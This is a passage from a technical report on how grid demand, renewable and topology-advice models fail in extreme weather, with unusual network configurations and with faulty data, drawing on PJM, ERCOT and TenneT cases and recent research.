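| Day | Error at the peak hour | Average hourly error | PJM's explanation |
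|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January | 4.07% | 2.01% | Demand lower than expected after a holiday, despite colder temperatures |
| 27 January | 7.65% | 4.59% | Much warmer than forecast |
| 28 January | 5.41% | 4.24% | Much warmer than forecast |

Fern arrived on 23 January. The error on the 20th came during an earlier cold spell, the day after Martin Luther King Day.

The three days differ in the kind of error they show. Let *f* be the demand model, *T̂* the forecast temperature, *T* the actual temperature and *y* the actual demand. The total error is then

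$$f(\hat{T}) - y = \big[f(\hat{T}) - f(T)\big] + \big[f(T) - y\big]$$

The first bracket is the input error and the second is the response error. An engineer can separate them after the event by rerunning the model with the actual temperature.

The second bracket, the response error, must account for the miss on 20 January. If the day was colder than forecast, as PJM's wording suggests, the correct temperature would have pushed the load forecast even higher. If it had added 1%, for example, the response error would be about 5%, partly offset by an input error in the opposite direction. If PJM meant only that the day was cold, as predicted, the whole 4.07% is response error. In either case, a better weather forecast would not have helped.

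Input error was probably the larger part of the forecast error on 27 and 28 January. PJM's *January Cold Weather Operations* (2026) shows that the effective temperature on the 27th, which takes wind into account, was 6 °F (about 3 °C) warmer than the forecast made on 22 January. PJM had used that forecast to predict a peak of about 147,000 MW. It started from the winter record of 144,000 MW, set a year earlier, and added roughly 2,000 MW for demand growth and another 2,000 MW for colder weather. The reasoning was sound given that forecast, but demand never went above 140,049 MW during the storm.

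The five-day-old forecast affected decisions in this case because PJM had to commit gas-fired plants by the morning of 23 January for a period that ran until the morning of the 27th. Normally, a forecast that old would matter little by the time the day came. The weather forecasts stayed too cold all week, even a day ahead.

Closed schools and government offices also lowered demand, so input error accounts for only part of the forecast error on those two days. PJM publishes its day-ahead forecast by 1 p.m., but schools announce closures between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m., so even with the right temperature, the model would have predicted the demand of a normal working day. PJM says it understands the effect of temperature on its error better than the effect of closures, which it has not quantified.

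ERCOT (2026) had forecast a potential peak of about 84,500 MW, assuming that no customers cut their consumption. ERCOT estimates that large customers cut 4,200 MW in oil and gas operations, 4,100 MW in cryptocurrency mining and nearly 700 MW in steel, data centres and hydrogen-related plants. Adding these reductions back gives an adjusted peak of 84,558 MW on Monday 26 January, almost exactly the forecast. Subtracting them from the adjusted peak implies that the grid served about 75,600 MW.

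That match is partly luck. ERCOT's *Winter Storm Fern* (2026) also attributes the low demand to cloud cover, which kept parts of Texas slightly warmer than expected, and to school and business closures. The adjusted peak doesn't account for either. Including them would raise it above the forecast, so either the model would have underestimated demand in the predicted conditions or the estimated cuts are too large.

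### What an operator should not conclude

PJM's load forecast was 7.65% too high on 27 January 2026. After Winter Storm Elliott, a natural rule to teach would have been that the model forecasts too low in extreme cold. A planner who followed that rule in January and raised the forecast by 7% would have increased the error to about 15%, or roughly 20,000 MW.

Scheduling too much generation usually does less harm than scheduling too little, but the harm grows in a long cold spell. To save fuel oil during Fern, PJM asked operators of oil-fired turbines with 32 hours of fuel or less to hold them back, which set aside about 5,000 MW for emergencies. Burning that oil for demand that never came would have left less for the following days.

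The planner could not have told from temperature alone which storm this was. PJM's demand-weighted average temperature fell to about −16 °C in Elliott and −14 °C in Fern. Wind made Elliott feel colder, and temperatures fell far faster than in Fern. Elliott struck at a holiday weekend, while Fern brought heavy snow and closures on working days. Two storms are too few to show which of these differences mattered most.

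A safer lesson is that errors grow in extreme cold and can be in either direction, so an operator should check temperature and demand separately. During Fern, the weather was warmer than forecast for several days, which suggested that the next forecast might also be too cold. On 23 December 2022, PJM's staff used low demand as their clue, and it misled them. Low demand can have several causes, some of which disappear when the front arrives.

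### Wind and solar

Wind and solar forecasts have their own failure conditions, some of which are easier to recognise because they involve a visible physical change.

Forecasts fail most abruptly in high wind. A turbine's output rises steeply with wind speed, levels off at its maximum and drops to zero at a cut-out speed, often about 25 metres per second, when the turbine shuts down to prevent damage. If the forecast for a 200 MW wind farm is 24 metres per second, the model predicts full output. If the wind instead reaches 26 and every turbine stops, an error of 2 metres per second in the wind forecast becomes an error of 200 MW in the power forecast. Averaging several weather scenarios doesn't solve this. If half of them are above the cut-out speed and the rest give full output, the average is 100 MW, which the farm is unlikely to produce.

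The direction of the forecast error depends on wind speed. At the British wind farms Somers studied, strong winds mostly brought more energy than the forecast band allowed. Above the cut-out speed, however, turbines shut down and the error becomes a shortfall. FERC and NERC list high-wind shutdowns among the causes of generator outages during Winter Storm Elliott.

Ice on a wind turbine's blades spoils their shape and can force the turbine to stop. A model that uses only wind speed will then predict too much output, even if the wind forecast is perfect. During Winter Storm Fern, icing made about 13,500 MW of wind capacity in Texas unavailable. This figure measures unavailable capacity, not forecast error. ERCOT points out that the loss of actual generation was smaller because the wind was also weaker.

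ERCOT's handling of Elliott shows how people can adjust for a failure condition they know in advance. Its meteorologists saw a risk that the usual forecasts would overestimate wind and solar power. Forecasts that allowed for icing were only slightly lower, so the meteorologists chose a more cautious level from the range of possible outcomes. For wind, the cautious forecast proved too low, while the usual one would have been slightly too high at the evening peak on 22 December. Clouds reduced solar output below even the cautious forecast, but the usual forecast would have missed by more.

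Over the four days of Winter Storm Elliott, ERCOT's day-ahead wind forecasts had an average error of 5.07%, compared with 3.6% for the whole month. The average error for solar was 2.72%, slightly below the month's 3.23%. Some of the extra wind error may have been deliberate, if ERCOT calculated it from the cautious forecast. The storm was a weak test of how forecasts handle icing, because no significant precipitation fell in Texas.

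A large change in output is not necessarily a forecast failure. SPP's wind output fell from a peak of 17,900 MW on 22 December to a low of 2,700 MW within the next two days. Before the front arrived, ERCOT had forecast a similar fall in Texas.

Solar forecasts can be too high on the sunny day after a storm because snow still covers the panels. The model receives a correct prediction of bright sunshine and forecasts high output, but little light reaches the cells. Prolonged cold makes the problem last longer, and after Fern it kept snow and ice from melting across much of PJM's territory. Households with snow-covered rooftop panels also draw more from the grid because they generate less of their own electricity. The demand forecast is then too low, which adds to the shortfall caused by the solar forecast.

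Solar forecasts can fail when smoke or dust dims the sun, because a weather model may treat the sky as clear. The US Energy Information Administration found that average solar output on California's main grid in the first half of September 2020 was nearly 30% below its July level (*Smoke from California wildfires decreases solar generation in CAISO*, 2020). Shorter days explain some of that drop, and the figure doesn't measure forecast error. Still, a model trained on clear summers would have had little basis for predicting the drop.

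A model trained on ordinary days will forecast ordinary solar output during an eclipse unless someone gives it the reduction in sunlight for each minute. Astronomers know the timing and path of eclipses years ahead, so these should be the easiest case. The operator can plan for the sharp fall in solar output and the equally sharp recovery, when other plants have to reduce their output quickly.

### Weather models in record conditions

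Many of these errors began with the weather forecast, and utilities such as Santee Cooper are now adopting AI models for that forecast too. These models often beat traditional physics-based ones on standard tests, but record-breaking weather is a harder test.

*Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhongwei Zhang, Erich Fischer and colleagues, 2025) examined heat, cold and wind that broke the records in the AI models' training period. It compared five versions of three AI models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi) with the European weather centre's main physics-based model. The physics-based model had smaller errors at nearly all forecast lengths. The AI models predicted record heat as too cool and record cold as too warm, and their errors were larger when the record was broken by a wider margin.

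For a grid that relies on electric heating and air conditioning, both of those errors make the demand forecast too low. At Santee Cooper, where one degree can change demand by 100 MW, a forecast three degrees too warm on a freezing morning would leave the utility about 300 MW short. However, the study measured weather, not demand, and it covers an earlier generation of models than WeatherNext 2, which Santee Cooper is adopting. It also doesn't explain Fern, when the weather forecasts were too cold.

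In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) directly tested what happens when extreme events are missing from the training data. They trained several versions of the weather model FourCastNet, including one on all the weather data from 1979 to 2015 and another on the same data without Category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones. The two were about equally accurate on global weather, but the second could not accurately forecast Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. When the researchers removed strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model kept some skill there, apparently because it had learned from storms elsewhere.

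That last result offers some hope for grid forecasts, since a neighbouring region's records may contain the kind of cold day that a utility's own records lack. But demand depends on how local homes are heated, which can differ between regions, whereas the physics of the atmosphere is the same over every ocean. A utility would have to test whether a neighbour's records improve its own forecasts for cold days.

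AI can forecast dangerous weather well when its training data include similar events, as hurricane forecasts show. Michael Lowry reported in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026) that Google DeepMind's model had predicted storm paths better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts in the season up to 6 September, by up to 30% five days ahead, and had matched them on storm strength. The comparison covers only part of one season, so a few storms could strongly affect the result.

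A better forecast of a hurricane's path helps a utility identify which power lines are at risk and decide where to send repair crews. It doesn't show how accurately the same model predicts an inland cold snap, or how much electricity people will use after a hurricane closes businesses and brings down local lines.

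## What happens to advisory tools when the network is in an unusual configuration?

A storm that brings down power lines also changes the network's topology, which is how its lines, transformers and busbars connect at a given moment. Demand forecasts mostly stay accurate, because homes that still have power use about as much as before. Advisory tools are more likely to fail, because a tool that suggests how to relieve an overloaded line has to predict where power will flow, and that depends on how the network is connected.

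### Why one switch changes every flow

Electricity flows along every available path, and more flows where the impedance (opposition to current) is lower. Suppose a power station at A sends 300 MW to a city at B. One line runs directly from A to B, a second from A to a substation at C, and a third from C to B. The lines are identical, so the route through C has twice the impedance of the direct line and carries half as much power. The direct line therefore carries 200 MW, and the other two carry 100 MW each. If the direct line fails, all 300 MW flows through C. If each line has a limit of 250 MW, both remaining lines are now overloaded, even though generation and demand haven't changed.

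Splitting a busbar also redirects power. A busbar is the metal conductor in a substation to which lines, generators and customers connect. Many substations have two, joined by a switch called a coupler. When an operator opens the coupler, the substation becomes two separate points on the network, and power that flowed through the coupler has to take another route. Operators sometimes do this because it can reduce the load on a congested line without paying a power plant to change its output.

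*Gradient-Free Topology Adaptation for Power Flow Surrogates via In-Context Whitening* (Jolotia and Pareek, 2026) points out that an outage changes the relation between a model's inputs and the correct output, which results in response error. In the example, demand and generation are the same before and after the fault, so a check on those inputs would raise no warning.

Training on every topology is impossible because there are too many. In a network of *n* lines, each line can fail together with any of the *n* − 1 others. Counting each pair once, a network of 1,000 lines has

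$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2} = \frac{1{,}000 \times 999}{2} = 499{,}500$$

double outages, and more than 166 million triple ones. Busbars add far more. With two busbars, each piece of equipment can attach to either, so a substation with 16 connections has 2^16, or 65,536, possible arrangements. Rivera, Bhagavathula and colleagues (2025), in *PFΔ*, give a figure of about 65,000 for a single substation in a standard test network of 118 buses (the points where equipment connects). For a whole network of 118 substations, *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) puts the theoretical upper limit at 2^532, a number with 161 digits. Most of those arrangements would be unworkable, but a developer would need examples of each workable one under many patterns of demand and generation.

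Conventional simulation covers the most likely outages by calculating the effects of each one. MISO tests more than 10,000 outage cases every five minutes, according to *Enhancing Power Flow Estimation with Topology-Aware Gated Graph Neural Networks* (2025). Researchers want learned models to do these calculations faster, which would let operators examine more cases.

### How a model represents the network

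A fully connected neural network takes a fixed list of numbers, in which position 37 might always hold the flow on one line. Some of these models receive no information about topology, so after an outage they give the same answer they would have given before it. In the example, such a model would still predict 200 MW on the fallen line.

Other fixed-input models have extra positions for each line's status. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (de Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova, 2025) tests one that receives zeros in place of a disconnected line's measurements, and a status of −1. If that line was never out of service in the training data, the model could not have learned what the −1 implies for the rest of the network. A newly built line has no position in the input list, so engineers have to change the model and retrain it.

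A graph neural network treats the grid as points joined by connections. The model updates each point several times by combining its numbers with those of its neighbours, using the same learned rule everywhere. When a line goes out of service, its connection disappears and the model can run on the new network immediately. But the learned rule still reflects the networks in the training data, so the output can look plausible for the new network while breaking basic physics, for example by having more power enter a substation than leave it. In the simplest designs, information moves only one connection per update, so a model with five updates can miss the effect of an outage ten substations away.

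### Tests on unseen outages

De Jong and colleagues compared a fixed-input model with graph networks on a 14-bus test grid. They trained the models to copy the switching actions of a program that finds good actions by simulating them. The training data covered the intact grid and six single-line outages, and the models were also tested on outages of two other lines. The fixed-input model chose the program's action 76.6% of the time on familiar topologies and 34.7% on the new ones. The better of two graph networks fell only from 78.5% to 65.1%. A graph network trained on the two new outages reached 80.7%, so those outages were not harder to learn.

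Graph networks can lose far more accuracy when trained only on an intact grid. Rivera and colleagues tested three of them on power flow, the calculation of voltages and flows from known demand and generation, and measured the average mismatch between the power entering and leaving each bus. The best model's mismatch was 0.027 on the intact 118-bus grid and rose 26-fold, to 0.70, with one line or generator out. If one unit is the customary 100 megavolt-amperes (roughly 100 MW), the mismatch rose from about 3 MW to 70 MW per bus.

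A buyer who tested the models only on the intact grid would have picked the wrong one for outages. One rival's mismatch was twelve times the winner's on the intact grid, but with a single outage it was 0.52, smaller than the winner's. Training on single outages as well as the intact grid largely solved the problem. The best model's mismatch was then 0.059 with one outage and 0.077 with two, although the training data included no double outages. This training slightly increased the mismatch on the intact grid, to 0.038.

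Some outages degrade a model's advice much more than others. Arowolo and Cremer (2025), in *Towards Generalization of Graph Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, trained a model to choose the cheapest generator outputs that respect the network's limits. When the model was trained only on the intact grid, the cost of its choices stayed within 3% of the optimum on several sets of unseen single outages. On the most varied 118-bus set, however, the gap was 6.9%, up from 0.10% on the intact grid. Adding the 100 most expensive outage cases to the training data cut it to 1.4%. These figures understate the danger, because a schedule can cost nearly the right amount and still overload a line. Arowolo and Cremer also found larger violations of the network's limits on unseen outages.

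In *Loop-OPF*, Chehade and Zhu (2026) measured overloads on networks of 300 to 9,241 buses. They gave two learned models the topology after each outage and recorded the worst overload in each test case. On the three congested networks, this overload averaged between 2.5% and 17.6% of the line's rating. About a quarter of the test cases had no outage, so these averages don't isolate the effect of new topologies. In a separate test on the 300-bus network, a schedule had to stay within limits for every line outage in a given set. Schedules from two other learned models met this requirement in only 1.4% and 15.7% of cases.

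Chehade and Zhu's own design kept the average worst overload to 1.6% or less. It repeats a conventional solver's steps and learns only the size of each step. The topology enters through the equations, so if the steps converge, the result is the true optimum for those equations, even on a topology absent from training. The comparison may make the design look somewhat better than it is, since Chehade and Zhu trained the rival models themselves. All the models used simplified equations that ignore voltage.

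Engineers can also correct a model after the topology changes. On a 30-bus grid with its two most heavily loaded lines out, Jolotia and Pareek found that a graph network's voltage error rose more than 200-fold, even though the model had received the new topology. They then solved 400 cases on the new topology conventionally and used the averages and spread of the results to adjust a simpler neural network's output, which cut that network's error 28-fold. For a 300-bus grid, they used 4,000 solved cases. An engineer could prepare such a correction before planned maintenance, but after a storm, someone would first have to determine the new topology.

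Operators have particular reason for caution when a model was trained on other grids. In *Toward Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Neural AC Power Flow*, Sanghi, Bhagavathula and colleagues (2026) trained graph networks on grids of 30, 57 and 118 buses and tested them on an unseen 500-bus grid. Training on all three small grids worked about as well as training on whichever one gave the best results alone, and worse than training on the 500-bus grid itself. Adding more random outages to the training data helped one model but could make the other two worse, possibly because some of the outages produced grids that could not have operated.

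### GridOptions at TenneT

TenneT, which runs the Dutch transmission grid, has put a topology advice tool called GridOptions into its control room. *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) describes it as the first of its kind in real use, and *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) calls it the first AI-based decision-support tool in a transmission operator's control room. But the first version, described in *GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues), contains no trained model. It searches through topologies and calculates the flows from physics, and its developers list machine learning as a possible way to speed it up. Its operating envelope therefore depends on the limits of the search rather than on training data.

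GridOptions recommends strategies for the next day. Each strategy sets the configuration of nine substations in a crowded part of the 110-kilovolt grid at every time step. In the full process, a fast approximate calculation screens the configurations and checks what would happen if any one element failed. The program then selects 20 to 30 strategies that differ from one another. PowerFactory, the simulator TenneT already uses in operations, recalculates each strategy's power flows with the full alternating-current equations.

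In the first deployment, TenneT replaced the daily search with a fixed shortlist of strategies because the search took too long and operators would have had to understand unfamiliar strategies every evening. Engineers update the shortlist less often, for example once a month, after going through new strategies with the operators. The PowerFactory simulation still runs on the shortlist for each new day.

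The operator sees a table of strategies. For each time step, it shows the highest line loading with everything in service and after the worst single failure, the number of substations to switch, and the number of open couplers. Yellow and red mark loadings above warning thresholds. The operator can open the detailed results for any hour, inspect the switch positions in each substation, and then choose a strategy. Operators prefer the default of keeping every coupler closed when that is feasible.

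Viebahn and colleagues report that fairly simple strategies often reduce the loading of congested lines by 10–20%, but they leave an analysis of many days to a later article. Leyli-abadi and colleagues, who include one of the tool's developers, argue that showing operators evidence for and against several options reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance. This is plausible, but they report no measurements of it.

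### What a simulation check catches

A physics-based check can catch a bad recommendation even if no one knows why the model made it. In the three-line example, a model trained on the intact network might advise raising output at A after the direct line has failed. A simulation with the correct topology would show at least 300 MW on lines that can carry 250 MW.

De Jong and colleagues measured the benefit of such a check by having their models run the simulated 14-bus grid. The table shows the share of days each model completed without the grid failing while an opponent program disconnected lines. The main training data did not include outages of those lines. In the middle column, the control program simulated each action first and did nothing if the action would have overloaded a line. In the last column, it also used simulation to search for a better action whenever a line exceeded its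 limit.

| Model | No check | Check only | Check and search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-input network | 83.7% | 87.9% | 94.5% |
| Better graph network | 88.0% | 91.5% | 95.4% |
| Graph network trained on these outages | 92.7% | 95.0% | 98.5% |

Doing nothing completed 54.2% of days. The models did better here than their accuracy suggests, partly because several actions can often solve the same problem. In every row, the search added more than the check did, because a check can reject a bad action but can't supply a good one that the model didn't propose.

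### What it misses

The check in that experiment used the same simulator as the test, so its network model was always right. In a control room, the simulation and the advisory tool may share a mistaken network model, perhaps because of a wrong switch signal. If both models list the failed direct line as in service, the simulation will show 200 MW on it and the advice will pass the check. In that case, agreement between the simulation and the tool isn't evidence that the advice is safe.

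A day-ahead check also relies on forecasts of demand and generation. Viebahn and colleagues call such data "usually flawed" and suggest retesting strategies on real-time measurements. The check does not calculate some other risks. Viebahn and colleagues list voltage deviations and dynamic security (stability after a fault) as possible additions to the objectives in GridOptions. Differences in voltage and phase angle across an open coupler also matter because they can prevent an operator from closing it again.

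Missing options are harder to notice than bad ones because the screen shows only what the search kept. GridOptions considers at most three open couplers at once and excludes any topology in which a single failure would cut off part of the network. These rules are sensible on an ordinary day, but after storm damage the best available topology might break one of them. If every strategy in the table is red, nothing on the shortlist works, but an experienced operator may still find a strategy that does.

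The simulation itself may fail to find a solution when a grid is near the limits of what it can carry. Rivera and colleagues ran a standard solver on 118-bus cases, including some deliberately close to voltage collapse, and it solved 65.7% of them. They started it from a standard initial guess. A control room can usually start from the grid's current state, which makes success more likely. Even so, an operator should treat a failed calculation as a possible warning about the grid rather than assume a software fault.

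### Configurations an operator can recognise

Operators can often see an unusual topology on the control-room diagram or in the outage schedule, unlike many other unfamiliar inputs. No experiment described here tested whether operators can recognise one, but the results suggest five situations to look for.

- In maintenance season, several lines may be out for weeks. The model may have trained on each outage separately but never on the combination, and the next fault comes on top of all of them. The schedule gives engineers time to test the tool in advance.
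- Storm damage tends to take out neighbouring lines together, often in weather that is also new to the forecasts. Training sets such as Rivera and colleagues' remove at most two components, chosen at random, so they contain few clusters of this kind.
- During islanding, part of the network separates and has to balance its own generation and demand. A tool that still treats the grid as one system may count on power that can't arrive. Jolotia and Pareek left out line outages that split the network, as did Chehade and Zhu in their test of schedules against a set of outages.
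- In restoration after a blackout, operators reconnect the grid piece by piece. The topology changes repeatedly, few generators are running, and lightly loaded lines can push the voltage too high. A tool designed to relieve overloads is then working on the wrong problem.
- New equipment may be in service before engineers have added it to the network model. The tool and its simulation check can then be wrong in the same way, so the operator needs to know when someone last updated the model.

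The number of elements out of service is only a rough guide to how far an operator can trust the tool, because losing the most heavily loaded line redirects far more power than losing an idle one. The operator needs to know which outages the tool's developers tested and how much power the missing line was carrying before it went out.

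## What does a tool do when its data stop or go wrong?

A wrong switch signal can cause errors in both an advisory tool and the simulation that checks it. Frozen sensors, late weather feeds and calendar mistakes can also cause forecast errors. These faults can occur when the weather and the grid are normal, and the tool often keeps producing numbers, so the operator may have no reason to suspect the data.

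### Where the data come from

Some telemetry is always missing. In Texas, about 96% of telemetry was available in 2025, according to Texas RE's *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance for the Texas Interconnection* (2026), an annual review by the body that monitors reliability there. Availability was 92.4% for the points most critical to the state estimator.

The state estimator is the program that reconciles measurements into one picture of the grid. It searches for the set of voltages *x* that best fits all the measurements at once, by making this sum as small as possible:

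$$\sum_i \frac{\big(z_i - h_i(x)\big)^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

Here *z* is a meter's reading, *h*(*x*) is the reading calculated from physics for voltages *x*, and *σ* is the meter's typical error, so more accurate meters get more weight.

In the three-line network described earlier, 200 MW flows directly from A to B and 100 MW goes through C. If the meter on the line from A to C fails, the estimator can still work out the line's flow, because C has no customers and all the power that enters it must leave. If the meter instead freezes at 100 MW while the power station raises its output to 360 MW, the other meters show 240 MW on the direct line and 120 MW leaving C, which reveals that the frozen reading is 20 MW too low.

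A demand forecast has much less of this protection. No law of physics ties tomorrow's temperature to the day of the week, so a wrong input rarely contradicts the others. The table shows what typically happens when each kind of data fails.

| Data | If they stop | If they are late or frozen | If they are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field telemetry | Forecasts for the next hour lose their starting point | A wind farm whose output is falling looks steady | A wrong switch signal gives the advisory tool the wrong topology |
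| State estimator | The advisory tool has no current flows to work from | Advice suits the grid as it was some minutes ago | Advice may overload a line that appears to have room |
| Weather feed | The demand model has only past demand, past weather and the calendar | The forecast misses a change that newer weather forecasts show | Input error, in either direction |
| Calendar | The model treats a holiday as a working day and forecasts too much demand | The model misses a new or moved holiday | A working day gets a holiday's low forecast |
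| Plant availability | Scheduling software can't tell which plants it can start | A plant that broke down an hour ago still counts as available | The schedule relies on missing power or starts plants it doesn't need |

*A Perfect Storm of Uncertainty*, a post by the forecasting software supplier Itron, shows how even calendar inputs can mislead a model when Christmas falls on a Sunday, as it did in 2022. Some companies closed on the Friday before, others on the Monday after, and some on both, and a single yes-or-no holiday input can't express these differences. Developers typically fit short-term models to three to five years of data, so other models' training data, like PJM's, probably included no Christmas on a Sunday.

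### Stop, hold or fill

When a value is missing, the simplest response is for the software to stop and show an error, so the operator knows there is no forecast. The software can also keep using the last value it received. *Learning Data-Driven Uncertainty Set Partitions for Robust and Adaptive Energy Forecasting* (Stratigakos and Andrianesis, 2025) describes this as the industry standard in short-term wind forecasting. The remaining option is to fill the gap with an estimate.

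*Load Forecasting in the Era of Smart Grids* (2025) gives a simple method for filling gaps in demand data, which is to average the values at the same hour on the day before and the day after. If demand at 6 a.m. was 40,000 MW on Monday and 44,000 MW on Wednesday, Tuesday's missing value becomes 42,000 MW. A live forecast on Tuesday can't use Wednesday's value, so it gets Monday's 40,000 MW. If a cold front arrived overnight and actual demand is 46,000 MW, the model starts from a figure 6,000 MW too low.

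An operator can often spot a held value because the line goes flat. An estimate is harder to notice because it rises and falls with the time of day, as a real reading would. It also passes a range check, since the software derived it from ordinary days. Better estimation methods make estimates more accurate on average, but also harder to tell from measurements.

Developers can hardly avoid filling gaps in training data. Many models need an unbroken run of past values, and *A Unified Variational Imputation Framework for Electric Vehicle Charging Data* (2026) calculates how few such runs survive. If 20% of values are missing at random and each example needs 21 values, only 0.8²¹ of the examples, about 0.9%, are complete. (Real gaps tend to come in blocks, which would leave more.)

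Data cleaning also affects what the published accuracy means. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Time Series Foundation Models for Electrical Load Forecasting* (2026) excluded every series with more than 20% of its values missing or with 24 or more identical values in a row, then filled the remaining gaps from earlier values. This is reasonable for comparing models, but a frozen meter produces a long run of identical values, so the results don't show how the models would handle a frozen meter.

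### How much the error grows

Stratigakos and Andrianesis measured the effect of missing readings on forecasts for a 100 MW wind plant in New York State. Their models used the last three readings, taken 15 minutes apart, from that plant and seven neighbours, plus an older weather-based forecast that was always available. When no readings were missing, the best model's typical error was 2.58% for forecasts 15 minutes ahead.

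In the harshest test, each plant's reading had a 20% chance of dropping out in any period and, once lost, a 90% chance of staying lost in the next. Under those rules, about two thirds of readings are missing and the average gap lasts two and a half hours. Even with the best method, which trains the model to rely more on the readings that remain, the error rose by about 5.6 percentage points, to roughly 8%. For forecasts four hours ahead, where the error was already 16.7%, the missing readings added only 1.7 points with the same method, because those forecasts depend more on the weather.

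Holding the last value worked well in gaps of one period but much worse in longer ones, because the latest reading becomes a less accurate estimate as time passes. A forecast that repeats the latest reading had errors of 3.5% after 15 minutes, 9.9% after an hour and 23.8% after four hours.

A feed that sends wrong values can do more harm than one that stops. *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty* (Kaljevic, Arzola and Zhang, 2026) tested day-ahead demand models with perfect information about the next day's conditions, with no such information, and with random errors added to it. The table shows the average error of Chronos-2, a model pre-trained on many kinds of data, after further training on each dataset. The moderate added errors are about as large as those of a simple statistical forecast of each input, and the severe ones are five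 times larger.

| Dataset | Perfect inputs | Moderate errors | No future inputs | Severe errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A North American utility | 1.99% | 2.58% | 2.69% | 5.62% |
| California | 2.13% | 2.60% | 2.55% | 3.75% |
| New England | 1.67% | 2.46% | 3.23% | 7.29% |

The first row is the clearest test of a weather feed, because temperature was the only input besides past demand and the calendar. New England's inputs include the grid operator's own day-ahead demand estimate, so losing them harms the forecast more. The added errors were independent from hour to hour, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of a steady bias, such as when a real weather forecast is too warm all night.

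Chronos-2 was the most accurate model on all three datasets when the inputs were perfect, but TimesNet was more accurate on all three when the input errors were severe. In *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) found similar reversals after adding stuck, missing, noisy and mistimed readings to real data. For a wind turbine, two models were slightly more accurate than a third on clean data, but the third had the lowest error when each model was tested with the fault that raised its error most. Rescaling each stretch of input, a common technique, lowered the error on clean data from an electricity transformer but made the models more sensitive to faults.

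Noise was the most damaging fault for the turbine forecasts, while stuck or missing readings were the most damaging when models had to predict all seven of the transformer's measurements. Windmann and colleagues simulated one fault at a time, but an ice storm could freeze several sensors and cut a communication link in the same hour.

*FUSION* (2025) reports an even sharper reversal on artificial data. Removing 30% of the values and adding noise and brief shocks raised the most accurate model's squared error about eightfold, from 0.119 to 0.983. Two other models started at about 0.46 and ended below 0.79. The test doesn't separate the effect of the gaps from that of the noise and shocks.

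### When the whole monitoring system fails

An energy management system, the control room's main software, collects telemetry, runs the state estimator and lets operators control equipment. NERC's *State of Reliability* (2025) counts 42 reportable failures of these systems in 2024, up from 33 in 2023, although the trend since 2020 is downward. In 27 of the 42, a control room completely lost its ability to monitor the grid or to control it. In another 10, the control room lost the state estimator or the program that uses the estimator's results to test possible outages. None of the failures caused a loss of generation, lines or customer load.

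Failures between 2020 and 2024 lasted 77 minutes on average. NERC calculates that the systems were available 99.992% of the time, which leaves about 42 minutes of outage a year for an average system. The availability figure overstates the reliability of the data supply as a whole, because the 231 failures reported over the five years all lasted more than half an hour, and a single frozen sensor or a late weather feed would not count.

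Software faults were the largest cause of failure. Faults including an expired network licence cut operators off from a system running at another site. One organisation lost all monitoring and control when it set up the time signal incorrectly while replacing a broken GPS clock. Most losses of the state estimator or outage testing came from errors in the model of neighbouring networks, including faulty topology.

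In a newer edition, released on 24 June 2026, NERC found that the grid remained reliable in 2025, according to the American Public Power Association (2026). For that year, Texas RE reviewed five losses of monitoring or control systems in Texas, which lasted about 79 minutes on average.

### ERCOT's double holiday

ERCOT's main demand forecast failed in December 2022 even though its data were arriving normally. ERCOT had built its models on software from Itron, whose products forecast about 65% of peak demand across nine North American grid operators. S&P Global reported that an upgrade went live on 6 December, with improvements for extreme weather and a wider choice of weather models.

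The new version also changed how the software adjusted for holidays, and it began subtracting the usual holiday drop in demand twice. If a holiday normally cuts demand by 5%, from 60,000 MW to 57,000 MW, a second 5% cut lowers the forecast to 54,150 MW. No major US holiday falls between 6 December and Christmas, so the fault was unlikely to appear in the forecasts before then.

ERCOT discovered the problem in the days before Winter Storm Elliott. The forecasts for 23 and 24 December were "obviously too low" (ERCOT, 2023), so staff switched to two backup models from outside vendors. Those forecasts were also too low, but better than the main ones with the double subtraction. Calvin Opheim, an ERCOT forecaster, later explained that the backup system, from General Electric, could use only one weather provider. Its errors were larger than those the Itron models would have made if they had been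 working.

Frank Monforte, Itron's director of forecasting solutions, disputed the cause, saying, "This was not an issue with the software." He believed that ERCOT had not had a chance to test the enhancements thoroughly and so chose to rely on other forecasts. The two accounts could both be true if the new version worked as designed but handled ERCOT's existing holiday settings differently, though neither includes that detail. In either case, running the upgraded models on a few past Christmases would probably have exposed the error. General Electric said it was confident in its software and was helping ERCOT configure it properly, which suggests that the backup's settings also needed attention.

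ERCOT's *Review of Winter Storm Elliott* (2023), a presentation to its board, reports that the models had no records of demand in such cold that were free of blackouts. During Winter Storm Uri in February 2021, ERCOT had ordered utilities to cut off customers, so the meters recorded less electricity than people would have used. The highest hourly figure was 69,812 MW, but ERCOT estimates that demand would have reached 76,819 MW without the cuts. A model trained on the recorded figures would learn that demand levels off in extreme cold, even though every meter was working correctly.

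According to ERCOT, the low forecasts during Elliott did not endanger the grid, because staff had prepared for more demand than the models predicted. ERCOT also planned to seek bids for another outside forecast as a backup.

### The envelope of a fallback

A fallback has limits too, and it may be least reliable in the conditions that make operators turn to it. A backup that relies on one weather provider is most vulnerable when weather forecasts are wrong, as they were during Winter Storm Elliott.

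Whether a held reading is still usable depends partly on its age. If a control room can tolerate a 10% error from the New York wind plant, a held value is usable for about an hour. The software could show the reading's age and mark it as expired after that.

At the North American utility, Chronos-2 had an average error of 2.69% when it received past temperatures but not the next day's, less than half its error with a severely wrong weather feed. But a forecast based only on past demand, past weather and the calendar can't anticipate a sudden cold front, so it would probably be least accurate on the day when the operator most needed it.

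Switching to another tool also helps little if both tools depend on the data that failed. Two demand forecasts from different vendors may use the same weather feed, so an operator choosing between them needs to know which inputs they share as well as how accurate each usually is.

### An alarm for a learned model

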